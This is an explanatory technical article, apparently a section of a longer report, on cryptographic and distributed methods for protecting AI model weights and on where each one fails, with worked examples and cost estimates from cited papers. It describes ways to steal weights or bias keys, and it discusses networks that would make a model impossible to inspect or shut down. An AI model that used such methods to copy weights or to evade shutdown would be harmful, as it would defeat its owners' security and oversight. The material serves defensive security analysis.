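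For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends protection even against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". The controls it proposes for this cover employees and contractors, up to the chief executive, but it is unclear whether "other insiders" includes a technician at a host. Under the same passage, developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need" to treat each other as threats to their weights, so Google could be both a rival and a host without counting as a threat. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

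### What the protection costs

With random shares at every host, the first test on seven billion weights took five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services*. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example is about 140 times larger, so a single token would take about 12 hours if the time grew in proportion. This estimate is crude, because later software should be faster than a first test and many large models use only some of their weights for each token.

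SLIP is much faster because it protects less. Refael and colleagues simulated a simplified Llama 2, split in a third of its layers, and estimated a delay of 0.22 seconds, of which the untrusted machine took 0.15, data transfer 0.07 and the trusted machine less than 0.001. The simulation covered only one type of layer and most of the weights were exposed, so the comparison isn't like for like, but the gap of more than a thousandfold shows how much hiding every weight slows a model down.

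An owner that mainly fears its hosts could instead run the model in an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents from the machine's operator. This slows the model far less, but the owner then depends on the chip's manufacturer and on nobody at the host breaking the hardware. Secret sharing removes that dependence, but at the speeds in that first test it is too slow for a chatbot. It may be acceptable for a job that needs only one token, such as deciding which of two categories a document belongs in, if the user can wait five minutes.

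## Creating shares without a dealer, from random keys to trained weights

If the hosts created the shares themselves and never assembled the full weights anywhere, a thief could not take the whole model from the owner's systems, and the checkpoint administrator and the share-generator operator would no longer be on the list of qualified sets. Cryptographers have been able to create keys this way since 1991, when Torben Pedersen published the first protocol for distributed key generation. Creating weights this way is much harder because they have to come from training.

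### Three hosts create a key that none of them knows

In Pedersen's protocol, every party acts as the dealer for a random number of its own, and the key is the sum of these numbers. For example, with three hosts, a threshold of two and arithmetic modulo 31, each host picks a random line, as in Shamir's scheme, and works out the line's height at x = 1, 2 and 3. It keeps one height and privately sends one to each of the other hosts.

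| | Line | For host A (x = 1) | For host B (x = 2) | For host C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host A picks | 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Host B picks | 9 + 7x | 16 | 23 | 30 |
| Host C picks | 20 + 2x | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Sum modulo 31 | 2 + 12x | 14 | 26 | 7 |

Each host then adds up its own column. Host A gets 7 + 16 + 22 = 45, which is 14 modulo 31, and the others get 26 and 7. These sums lie on the line 2 + 12x. The key is its constant term, 2, which comes from adding the constant terms of the hosts' lines (4 + 9 + 20 = 33, which is 2 modulo 31). Any two hosts could recover the key, for instance with 2·14 − 26 = 2, but none of them knew it when they picked their lines, and no machine has had to compute it since.

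Host A knows its own contribution, 4, but it sees only one point on each of the other two lines, so, as before, it learns nothing about the 9 or the 20.

A host could send false values, so each one also publishes commitments to the two numbers that define its line. In a toy version, the commitment to a number n is 91^n modulo 311. (The powers of 91 repeat after 31 steps, which fits arithmetic modulo 31.) Host B commits to 9 and 7 by publishing 234 and 250. Host A can test the 16 it received by checking that 91^16 and 234 × 250 are equal modulo 311. Both are 32. With numbers this small, anyone could list all 31 powers and find the 9, but at realistic sizes nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from its commitment. If a test fails, the host complains publicly and the accused host has to publish the right value. If the accused host doesn't, the others leave its line out of the sum.

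The commitments also give the hosts a public key to go with the secret one. They multiply their commitments to the three constant terms, 83 × 234 × 168, and get 195, which is 91² modulo 311.

### How one host can bias the key

In 1999, Rosario Gennaro and three other cryptographers showed that a dishonest participant can influence which key is generated. Suppose host C wants an even public key. It waits until the others have published 83 and 234, then calculates that the key will be 195 if its own line is included and 83 × 234 = 140 (mod 311) if it is not. Host C therefore sends another host a false value and ignores the resulting complaint, so the others drop its line and the public key is 140. Each candidate key is even about half the time, so host C gets an even key in about three cases out of four.

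Host C does not learn the secret key this way, but a security proof that assumes an evenly distributed key no longer applies. Gennaro's group repaired the protocol by having the hosts decide whose lines count before they publish the numbers that make up the public key. Until then, the hosts use commitments that reveal nothing about the constant terms. If a host cheats when publishing its numbers, the others reconstruct its contribution instead of dropping it, so cheating no longer changes the key.

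The repair isn't always necessary. Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, showed that Pedersen's simpler protocol is good enough for some uses, including a threshold version of Schnorr signatures. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* contains a similar proof for a wider class of encryption and signature schemes. But according to Katz, in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation*, most protocols that rely on messages arriving on time still let one corrupt party either bias the key or prevent the others from finishing. He also proves that no protocol with a single round of messages can avoid bias.

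These defects are manageable, and companies use distributed key generation to protect real money. This method assumes that the hosts are separate, but at Multichain every node ran under one cloud account.

### Why trained weights are harder

A trained weight has to be a particular number, so the hosts can't make one by adding up random numbers. They can make the starting weights that way, because those are random. However, developers usually draw starting weights from a bell curve around zero. If two hosts each drew a number from a bell curve and added them, each host could roughly estimate the sum from its own number, which it couldn't do with a number drawn evenly from 0 to 30. The hosts could avoid this by jointly generating random bits and using shares of those bits to compute numbers that follow the bell curve, but this would hardly be worth the trouble, because the starting weights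 contain nothing the model has learned. The owner could publish them without giving away the trained model, as long as every later change stayed secret.

Keeping those changes secret is the difficult part. Each change depends on the current weights and the training data, and anyone who knows the starting weights and sees every change can add them up to get the trained weights. The hosts therefore have to run every training step on shares.

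### One training step on shares

A model with a single weight w predicts a number by computing w·x. The weight is 0.75, the input x is 0.5 and the correct answer is 0.125. As in the earlier examples, the hosts multiply everything by 16 and work modulo 256, so they hold shares of 12, 8 and 2. The shares of the weight are again 201 and 67, but this time the hosts created them jointly.

1. **Forward pass.** The hosts multiply 12 by 8 with a Beaver triple, get 96, and scale it back to 6. The prediction is 0.375.
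2. **Loss.** This measures how wrong the prediction is, here as half the square of the error. Training needs only the error itself, 6 − 2 = 4, or 0.25. The hosts subtract their shares without exchanging anything.
3. **Gradient.** This is the direction and rate at which the loss grows with the weight. It equals the error times the input, 4 × 8 = 32, which the hosts scale back to 2. They need a second triple for it.
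4. **Update.** The hosts multiply the gradient by a public learning rate of 0.5, which gives 1, and subtract it. The new weight is 11, or 0.6875.

If the hosts' shares of that last 1 are 90 and 167, the first host computes 201 − 90 = 111, and the second computes 67 − 167 = −100, which is 156 modulo 256. Adding 111 and 156 gives 267, which is 11 modulo 256. Neither host has seen the old weight, the change or the new weight.

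They must not reveal any intermediate numbers either. Someone who knew that the input was 0.5 and saw the prediction of 0.375 could divide the prediction by the input to get the weight. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests an equivalent attack on a language model. Three earlier methods for secret fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) show some intermediate results to the company that supplies the data. That company could use the model's internal values for one batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the secret weights that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2 per cent of test inputs. When the company saw only the scores for each possible answer, but added public sentences of its own to the batch, the copy still matched the original on about 94 per cent.

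Engineers normally watch the loss during training to spot problems. Here, that would mean opening one number per step. This leaks much less than the values in these attacks, but the loss still depends on the weights.

### Where the time goes

A language model goes through the same four stages, but with many more weights and different functions between the multiplications. Xie and colleagues worked with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 24 layers and about 355 million weights. They kept those weights public and trained only a small set of extra weights in the top eight layers, using shares. The table shows the resources used for one step on a batch of 32 short film-review sentences.

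| Stage | What the hosts compute | Seconds | Gigabytes per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | Sums of inputs times weights | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Softmax | How much each word draws on the others | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| GELU | A curve that flattens negative values | 26.5 | 15.3 |
| LayerNorm | Rescaling of the internal values | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss | The error in the answer | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Backward pass | The gradients | 9.5 | 2.9 |
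| Update | The change to the extra weights | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | | 59.6 | 25.9 |

GELU accounts for more than half of the communication here, though it takes almost no time in ordinary training. For each internal value, the hosts must compute on shares whether it lies between −4 and 4, and inside that range they evaluate a seventh-degree polynomial. A single comparison on full-length shares requires 432 bytes of communication per party. Xie and colleagues reduced this to 192 or 88 bytes by comparing shortened shares where a small mistake does no harm.

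The matrix products need little communication only because most of the weights are public, so each host can multiply its own shares by them without exchanging messages. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SecP-Tuning*, measured a training step in which all of RoBERTa-large's weights were secret and all of them changed, on texts of up to 512 tokens. The hosts exchanged 260 gigabytes in the forward pass, 691 in the backward pass and 19 in the update. The step took 11 minutes according to the printed total, or 13 according to the sum of the stages. These figures are rough, since the test network could not have carried that much data in that time. The reported volume may count the same message at more than one machine.

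Rounding causes a different problem. After each multiplication, the hosts have to cut the result back to its usual number of digits. Each host can do this with little computation by shortening its own share, but very occasionally the two shortened shares no longer combine correctly and the result is wrong by about four billion. This spoils one answer in ordinary use of a model, but in training the error gets into the weights and the running averages that the update rule keeps from step to step, so it distorts every later step.

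Xie and colleagues solved this by discarding the bad steps in secret. The hosts check on shares whether any gradient is larger than 10, which only a failed rounding normally produces. The outcome is a shared bit o, equal to 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it isn't, and they replace each weight w by

w + o·(w′ − w)

where w′ is the weight after the update. If o is 0, nothing changes, and neither host can tell. The method discarded about a tenth of the steps on short film-review sentences and half of them on longer restaurant and shop reviews. Without it, accuracy on a reasoning task stayed near chance.

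### What researchers have trained so far

Early experiments trained small networks from scratch. *QUOTIENT* (2019) presents a two-party method that came close to ordinary accuracy on four of five datasets and, over a long-distance connection, ran more than 50 times faster than the best earlier method. It uses techniques for training with whole numbers that engineers had developed for small embedded devices. General-purpose software such as CrypTen was also used mostly to train image classifiers.

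Some encrypted training from scratch still uses very small networks. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) used homomorphic encryption, which lets one machine compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Training a network to recognise handwritten digits took 49 minutes on a graphics processor, for ten passes through 4,800 images. In a single run of each, the network reached 90.35 per cent accuracy with encryption and 90.41 per cent without. This method creates no shares for hosts to pool, but anyone with the decryption key can read the weights. That key is random, so several parties could in principle create it jointly, as in Pedersen's protocol.

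The experiments on language models start with models that have already been trained. Luo and colleagues used servers with one A100 graphics processor each, on a simulated local network of 3 gigabits per second. Fine-tuning all of RoBERTa-large on shares to tell positive film reviews from negative ones took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes of communication, although the training set had only 16 examples of each kind. They report an accuracy of 85.4 per cent, which may come from ordinary training rather than training on shares. Fine-tuning the whole model was only their baseline, but it is the closest of these experiments to a model without a dealer, since the fine-tuned weights can stay in shares. The starting weights still came from a developer that had them in plaintext.

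Luo and colleagues proposed a faster method that needs no gradients. The hosts run the model on shares and return its scores to the data owner, who tries small changes to the input and keeps those that help. This took 8.8 hours, but the model's weights never change. The returned scores are also among the intermediate results that Xie and colleagues exploited.

Xie and colleagues needed 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes per party for the same film-review task, on two A100 servers and the same simulated network. Accuracy was 86.4 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for plaintext training. On the longer reviews, training took 11.8 hours and accuracy was 90.3 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent in plaintext.

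The 2.5 hours was measured on a local network, which independent hosts would probably not share. Over a simulated long-distance connection, the time rose to 27.7 hours. The reported times also leave out the time needed to prepare the random numbers. Xie and colleagues took these from a trusted supplier who must not collude with either party, so their protocol again has the qualified set {triple supplier, host A}.

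### An estimate for a frontier model

Nobody in this literature has trained a large language model from scratch on shares, so any figure for one is an extrapolation. The film-review sentences average 17 tokens, or about 544 tokens per batch. At 59.6 seconds per step, the two servers process about nine tokens a second. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens, fewer than many current models are trained on, would take about 3,500 years.

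One A100 could train RoBERTa-large in plaintext on a trillion tokens in about half a year, assuming the usual six operations per weight per token and 40 per cent of the chip's top speed. Training on shares therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as much processor time. If the ratio were the same for a frontier model, a run that takes three months in plaintext would take some 2,500 years on the same number of processors.

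The estimate could be too high or too low. Functions such as GELU take up a smaller part of the work in wider models, which would reduce the ratio. But Xie and colleagues kept most weights public and computed only eight of 24 layers on shares, so a fully secret run would be slower. Their fast rounding method also spoiled half the steps at about 3,200 tokens per batch, so it would spoil practically every step at the batch sizes frontier developers use, which run to millions of tokens. Even if better protocols made training a hundred times faster, the three-month run would still take 25 years. Other proposals, such as Unextractable Protocol Models, avoid most of this slowdown by distributing the training without computing on shares.

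### Hiding only a small added set of weights

The owner could instead train the main model in the usual way and keep only a later addition secret. The extra weights in the experiment by Xie and colleagues form an adapter of a common type called LoRA. Where the model multiplies its internal values h by a matrix W, the adapter adds a second product:

hW + hAB

W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million weights, and does not change. A has 1,024 rows and four columns, and B has four rows and 1,024 columns, so together they have 8,192 weights. The experiment used 16 such pairs, for a total of 131,072 secret weights, or about 0.04 per cent of the model.

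Everything else remains exposed. A thief on the owner's side could still copy the main model and train a new adapter for it with a few examples. Xie and colleagues give a rough indication of how well such an adapter would work. They compared a protected adapter with one that the data's owner had trained alone on 32 film reviews. The protected adapter, which was also trained on 4,000 other examples, was right in 90.4 per cent of cases, and the other in 86.4 per cent. The gap was larger on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the scores were 76.8 and 65.1 per cent. A secret adapter is therefore most useful when the owner's advantage comes from scarce data used in the last stage of training, and of little use when it comes from the main model.

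The published protocols also return the result to the owner. The protocol of Xie and colleagues ends by revealing the adapter to the company that owns it. In *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the owner's server has the trainable weights in plaintext and splits them again in every round, so it is still a dealer. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, but its encryption protects the customer's data and gradients from the machines that do the work, and the main weights are public.

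An owner that wanted nobody to have the adapter could change the last step so that the adapter stays in shares. The hosts would then have to run the model on shares, at least from the first layer with an adapter onward, because the model's internal values would otherwise reveal the adapter. This would slow down every answer to protect a small part of the model.

### Training the model again

Even if a company trained a whole model on shares and no plaintext copy ever existed, it would still have the data, the training code and the computers, so it could run the same code again in plaintext. The new weights would differ unless the company also reproduced every random choice, but the model would probably be about as capable. By the estimate above, the second run would cost about a ten-thousandth as much as the first, so any owner that could pay for training on shares could easily afford to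 repeat it in plaintext.

Stealing a model by rerunning its training is harder than copying a stored checkpoint. An engineer with the right password can copy a checkpoint in hours, whereas a frontier training run ties up thousands of processors for weeks or months, and colleagues would probably notice. A thief who copied only the data and the code would need a comparable set of computers elsewhere. Training on shares would therefore stop an engineer who can read one storage system, but not a chief executive who can order another training run.

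## Training a model across many parties so that none assembles it

Training on shares is slow because the hosts hide every number from one another. Training is much faster if each participant can read one part of the model and the only aim is to stop anyone from collecting all the parts. The participants cut the network into blocks of consecutive layers, and each holds one block.

A participant can train its block without seeing the others. The first participant runs its layers on a piece of text and passes the resulting internal values to the next, and so on until the last one computes the loss. The gradients pass back along the same route, and each participant uses them to update its own weights. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism and already use it inside data centres. Training this way needs no dealer, because the starting weights are random and each participant can draw its own.

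Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, wants to use this kind of training to pay people for lending their computers. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) proposed that contributors should own part of the model and earn money when others use it. This plan fails if any contributor can take the whole model and serve it more cheaply elsewhere.

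Pluralis has shown that the training itself works. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Members of the public contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors. The run handled about 170,000 tokens a second, at 63 per cent of the efficiency of an ordinary cluster. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take 68 days, compared with the 3,500 years estimated above for two servers training a much smaller model on shares. Pluralis used far more hardware, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

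### A block is not a share

The speed comes from giving up the secrecy of shares. Each block contains working layers in plaintext, so a host with 10 of a model's 20 blocks has half the model.

The difference between additive shares and blocks is greatest when a thief has nearly all the pieces. A thief with 19 of 20 additive shares learns nothing about the weights, while one with 19 of 20 blocks can freeze them and train a replacement for the missing block, which should take far less compute than training the whole model.

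In an open network, a thief can also collect blocks one after another by leaving and rejoining under new names. Suppose there are ten copies of each of the 20 blocks, and the thief controls one machine in a thousand. If the network reassigned its machines at random every 30 seconds, the thief would have a 99.9 per cent chance of having held every block within about eight hours. If the model were still being trained, the blocks collected earlier would be out of date by then, but blocks from a finished model stay usable.

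### Folding in a random matrix

In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try to make model blocks collected at different times unusable together. They first presented the method in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

Suppose host A's block ends by multiplying its internal values by a matrix V, and host B's block begins by multiplying what it receives by U. Together they multiply by V·U. Every so often, host A draws a random matrix T that has an inverse, and sends both to host B. The hosts then make these replacements and delete T:

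V becomes V·T

U becomes T⁻¹·U

The new product is V·T·T⁻¹·U. Since T·T⁻¹ cancels out, this equals V·U, and the model gives the same answers as before.

For example, with a semicolon between rows, let V = (1, 2; 0, 1) and U = (2, 0; 1, 1), so that V·U = (4, 2; 1, 1). If T = (0, 1; −1, 0), its inverse is (0, −1; 1, 0), and the hosts get

V·T = (−2, 1; −1, 0)

T⁻¹·U = (−1, −1; 2, 0)

Multiplying these two gives (4, 2; 1, 1) again. But a thief who combines the old V with the new U gets (3, −1; 2, 0), which is wrong.

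This thief could still repair the mismatch, because host B received T. The protection starts when the two blocks are further apart in time. If the thief copied host A's block after the first transform and took over host B's place for the third, making the blocks fit would require T₂·T₃, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix, but the thief would have seen only T₃. Newcomers therefore have to wait two rounds before they get a block. In Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, a bridge matrix is 2,048 by 2,048, with about four million unknown entries.

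Language models also have skip connections, which carry values past a group of layers unchanged. Each participant keeps these consistent by adding a matrix that absorbs the transforms from both edges of its block. A stolen block then has to match both its neighbours at the same moment.

### What the experiments found

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms in a row to two finished models, Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B. Perplexity rose by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. The researchers fixed this by keeping a high-precision copy of each block on disk, transforming that copy, and rounding the result each time for use.

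At one transform every 30 seconds, the 10,000 transforms cover about three and a half days of service. For the Llama model, this schedule added about 3 per cent to the running time, 0.1 per cent to the network traffic and 10 per cent to the graphics memory.

The training experiments used GPT-2 models of three sizes and 1.9 billion tokens of web text. The final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17 with transforms, compared with 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without them. These transforms were orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the internal values without stretching them. Matrices that also stretched the values by up to about 1 per cent did no harm, but with stretching of up to about 65 per cent, the largest model's loss rose to 5.13.

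The method also restricts the choice of update rule. AdamW, a common one, keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the signs, which the participants need to convert the average to fit the transformed weights. Long and colleagues used Muon instead. They ran all their tests on single machines that simulated the participants, so they did not measure the delays of a real network or leaks through timing.

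They also tested what a thief could do with a full set of mismatched blocks. They cut Llama 3.2-1B at every layer and stitched together layers from different times. The stitched model's perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as with random weights. Further training brought it down to 20, close to the original's 19, but took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to reach 20 from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80 per cent.

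Long and colleagues think that anything above 10 per cent is very likely beyond individual attackers and coalitions. That view is plausible for a few dishonest volunteers, but a rival developer could afford it and might save up to 40 per cent of the cost of a training run. The thief in this test used ordinary fine-tuning. It might be cheaper to freeze the stolen blocks and train only the bridge matrices, which have far fewer entries than the model has weights, but Long and colleagues report no test of this.

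### The odds of collecting a matching set

For models with skip connections, Long and colleagues estimate the probability that a thief gets a matching set of blocks as

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

- p is the fraction of all machines that the thief controls
- R is the number of copies of each block
- S is the number of blocks
- T is the number of time steps, with one transform per step, and has nothing to do with the matrix T

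At any one step, the thief holds a copy of a given block with probability about pR. The thief can combine blocks from three consecutive steps, having seen the transforms that link them, by converting everything to the middle step. This raises the probability of holding a given block to about 3pR, and of holding all S blocks to about (3pR)^S. There are T − 2 such three-step windows.

With p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 20, 3pR is 0.03, and 0.03²⁰ is about 3.5 × 10⁻³¹. Over a million steps, which take almost a year at 30 seconds each, the probability of success is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁵.

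The protection disappears quickly as the thief's share of the machines grows. With p = 0.01, the exact formula gives a probability of about two in a million. With p = 0.03, the short formula breaks down, giving about 122,000, which can't be a probability. The exact formula shows that the thief is practically certain to succeed within the million steps, and could expect to do so after about ten days. Long and colleagues say that their security depends on most participants being honest, but here 3 per cent of the machines is enough to defeat it. Adding copies of each block to serve more users also raises the risk, because the formula depends on p times R.

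The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the thief gets a new random place at every step, which the waiting period prevents.

In another respect it seems much too optimistic, because a thief can learn a bridge matrix by holding the same block twice. In the example, host A's matrix was V = (1, 2; 0, 1) before the transform and V·T = (−2, 1; −1, 0) after it. Someone with both copies can multiply the second by the inverse of the first:

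(1, −2; 0, 1) · (−2, 1; −1, 0) = (0, 1; −1, 0)

This is T. The same calculation works however many transforms lie between the two copies. Some matrices in a real model are not square, but least squares gives the same result if the matrix has full rank.

The thief can therefore collect the blocks in neighbouring pairs, holding blocks 1 and 2 together at one time, blocks 2 and 3 together at another, and so on, instead of getting all 20 within three steps. By comparing the two copies of block 2, the thief can work out how to convert block 1 to fit block 3. With p = 0.001, the thief holds a given pair of neighbours together about once in 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, the thief would almost certainly collect every pair if places are random at every step, as the formula assumes.

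This attack works best on a finished model. During training, the two copies also differ by the updates made in between, so the answer is only approximate. Long and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which the thief works out the bridge matrix from the internal values that the same input produces at two different times. They propose checking for participants who send suspicious values, but this wouldn't detect someone comparing two copies of a block on their own machine. They also mention that the network could permanently restrict each participant to one block, but it would then have to recognise a participant who came back under a new name.

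### One operator in every stage

Blocks held at the same time fit together without any bridge matrix, so the transforms do not protect against someone who administers all the machines.

Avraham and colleagues' description of the Pluralis-8B training run suggests that the company, Pluralis, had the full weights, although they write that no single party ever does. Pluralis ran the first and last blocks itself and let contributors hold only the ones in between. Its own machines averaged the weights of the different copies of these middle blocks and saved checkpoints of them to cloud storage. Its admission server decided who got which block. A snapshot of Pluralis's dashboard, taken during the run, attributes 92 per cent of the computing power to the company and 8 per cent to contributors. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised and call decentralisation a goal for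 later.

The run apparently didn't use the transforms either. It used AdamW, and Avraham and colleagues present the transforms as an extension. The list of underlying research in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which covers runs up to September 2026, doesn't include them.

An owner that uses two fixed hosts would gain little from the transforms, which protect against participants who join and leave. If host A holds the first half of the model and host B the second, the minimal qualified set is {host A, host B}, as with two shares, but each host can read its own half without the other. As with shares, an engineer whose deployment credential gives access to both hosts can collect both halves at once.

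### Weights that nobody can inspect

Long and colleagues warn that if the method did work as intended, nobody could inspect or disable the weights. That would rule out some safety evaluations and let someone host a harmful service without fear of a takedown or a forensic investigation. They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the measurements. This would cover what the model does, but many tests need the whole weights.

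Such networks would also make a model harder to switch off, which Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, considers their greatest long-term risk. The model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its blocks, and they have a financial reason to stay. During training, outsiders could try to ruin a dangerous model by joining and sending bad gradients, but better checks on participants' work would block this too.

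Long nevertheless argues that such networks reduce risk overall, partly because nobody acting alone could take the weights and remove the model's safeguards. Participants would have to agree to any change. This is an advantage over publishing the weights, but only if the weights cannot be extracted, which the comparison of two copies calls into question.

An owner with two contracted hosts could shut down the service by ordering either one to stop, even without a login to their machines, so the owner would not have the problem in this form.

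## The plaintext copies an owner keeps for training and testing

An owner that trains a model in the usual way could still try to remove its own access afterwards by splitting the weights, checking that the hosts can run the model, and deleting the original. The checkpoint administrator would then no longer be on the list of minimal qualified sets.

Owners keep working on a model after they release it, and most of that work needs plaintext weights. The durations in the table are rough estimates.

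| Use | How long the owner needs plaintext | Could the hosts do it on shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Weeks per run, for as long as development continues | Only at about 10,000 times the processor time |
| Generating data for reinforcement learning | The whole run, on many machines | Far too slowly |
| Safety evaluation | Days or weeks per version | Yes for simple questions, no for tests that retrain the model |
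| Interpretability | As long as researchers study the model | Only for measurements chosen beforehand |
| Compression | Hours or days per version | Yes for simple rounding |
| Conversion for other chips | Hours per version and chip type | Mostly yes |
| Backup | Not at all | Yes |

Reinforcement learning creates the most copies. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Usually one set of machines writes the answers and another does the training, so the machines writing answers need new weights every few steps. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that it could replace all the weights of its trillion-weight model Kimi K2 on those machines in under 30 seconds. If hosts computed the answers on shares at five minutes per token, a single answer of 10,000 tokens would take 35 days.

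Many safety tests need only the model's answers, so testers could send questions to the hosts as any user would. A multiple-choice test needs only a one-token answer to each question, and the hosts could work on many questions at once. But testers also want to know what a thief could do with the model. One way to find out is to train away its refusals, which requires the weights. Without such tests, they might judge the model safer than it is.

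Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test and watched how the model's behaviour changed. Hosts could use their shares to check for a pattern that researchers already know, and reveal only whether it is present. But researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for have to see the internal values. Xie and colleagues showed that someone who sees enough of these values can build a close copy of the secret weights.

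Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model can run on cheaper machines. If rounding one weight on shares takes as much communication as one full-length comparison, which was 432 bytes in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, a trillion weights would take 432 terabytes per host. Sending that much data would take about 13 days at their test network's three gigabits per second. An owner could tolerate that once per version. The better compression methods also run the model on sample texts to decide how to round, which would add a lot of time.

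Each type of chip needs the weights in its own order and number format. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it served Claude on three types: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. A host can reorder its share by itself, because moving a weight's shares to a new position moves the weight too. Hosts that compute on shares also use whole numbers throughout, so they don't need the chip's usual format. The owner needs plaintext to convert the weights only if it also serves the model unsplit somewhere, and the machines there have the plaintext anyway.

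Backups are the easiest plaintext copies to replace with shares. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could keep shares in three vaults, any two of which would be enough to recover the model. An owner that wanted to train a stored model again could rebuild the plaintext, use it and delete it. Shamir's cheque-signing device does the same with its key, but the whole key exists only during signing, whereas the plaintext weights would exist for the weeks a training run takes.

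An owner could therefore delete the original of a model it has stopped developing. For a model still in development, the owner can at best reduce the number of copies, as the research organisation RAND advises, or do some of the work inside enclaves.

### When a host also trained the model

Deleting the owner's copies doesn't protect the weights if another company has already copied them. Suppose the owner rents host A's machines for training and later splits the finished model between host A and host B. During training, anyone at host A with enough access to those machines could have copied a checkpoint. If someone did, {host A} is a qualified set, whatever host B does with its share. Leaving host A out of the split wouldn't help, because host A would still have its copy.

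That copy would be of the version host A saw. If the owner then trained the model further on its own machines, host A would lack the later changes, but it would still have a model that took most of the money spent on training to produce.

Leading developers train and serve models on the same clouds. Anthropic named Amazon its main training partner in November 2024, and Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud. Anthropic has also trained on Google's cloud, which sells access to Claude too. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft then sold access to the model through that cloud. OpenAI has since added other suppliers. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on its own machines, so it is both owner and host.

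An owner that trains its model on a cloud company's computers and splits the weights only for serving still has to trust that company not to take a copy, though nothing here suggests that any cloud company has done so. Splitting the weights makes more sense for an owner that trains on its own computers, as Yuan and colleagues did.

### Why new shares don't cancel an old copy

Hosts can make stolen shares useless with proactive refresh, which replaces all the shares at regular intervals. Refresh doesn't change the secret, so it has no effect on plaintext copies the owner may have failed to delete. In 1991, Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung proposed the underlying threat model, in which an attacker moves from one machine to another over time.

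In the earlier example, someone refreshed the shares of the secret 12 by adding the line 9x. The hosts can choose that line together, much as they create a key. Each host picks a random line that is zero at x = 0 and sends every other host the line's height at that host's x-value.

| | Line | Host A (x = 1) | Host B (x = 2) | Host C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host A picks | 4x | 4 | 8 | 12 |
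| Host B picks | 11x | 11 | 22 | 2 |
| Host C picks | 25x | 25 | 19 | 13 |
| Sum modulo 31 | 9x | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Old shares | 12 + 5x | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| New shares | 12 + 14x | 26 | 9 | 23 |

Each host adds its sum to its old share, then deletes the old share. An intruder inside host A during the refresh can see how the share changes, so the security analysis treats host A as compromised both before and after the refresh.

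The refresh must leave the weight at 12, because otherwise the hosts would be running a different model. Someone who copied the weight itself therefore still has the correct value.

A complete set of old shares can still reconstruct the weights, however often the hosts refresh theirs. If the owner keeps such a set for a rollback, it is as useful to a thief as a plaintext copy.

LastPass could replace its stolen cloud access keys because a key is useful only while some other system accepts it. Stolen model weights, however, run on any suitable computer without anyone's approval. The owner can make the stolen model less valuable by training a better one, but can't stop the stolen model from working.

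### World's iris codes

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a rare case of a dealer that said it had deleted its plaintext. The project gives people a digital ID that shows they are human and have not registered before. A scanner called an Orb photographs a person's eyes and turns each iris into a code, which *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes as a string of 12,800 bits. The system compares the new codes with all the stored ones and rejects the person if it finds a close match.

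At first, the Worldcoin Foundation kept the codes in plaintext in a single database. In May 2024 it split each code into two shares, and it announced that it had "securely deleted" the previous system, including the codes.

BayLDA, Bavaria's data-protection authority for the private sector, still could not verify the deletion when it ruled on the project in December 2024 (BayLDA, 2025). The Foundation had dated the deletion to 15 May in one letter and 8 May in another. As a precaution, the regulator ordered the Foundation to erase any old European codes it still had and to explain in writing how it had done so. It set penalties of €50,000 for failing to erase the codes and €5,000 for failing to confirm the erasure. The company said it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024).

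The 2024 split also left plaintext in the system. Each new code still went from the Orb to the project's servers and then to both share-holders, encrypted only in transit. The share-holders compared it with the stored shares before splitting it, so both saw every new code in full.

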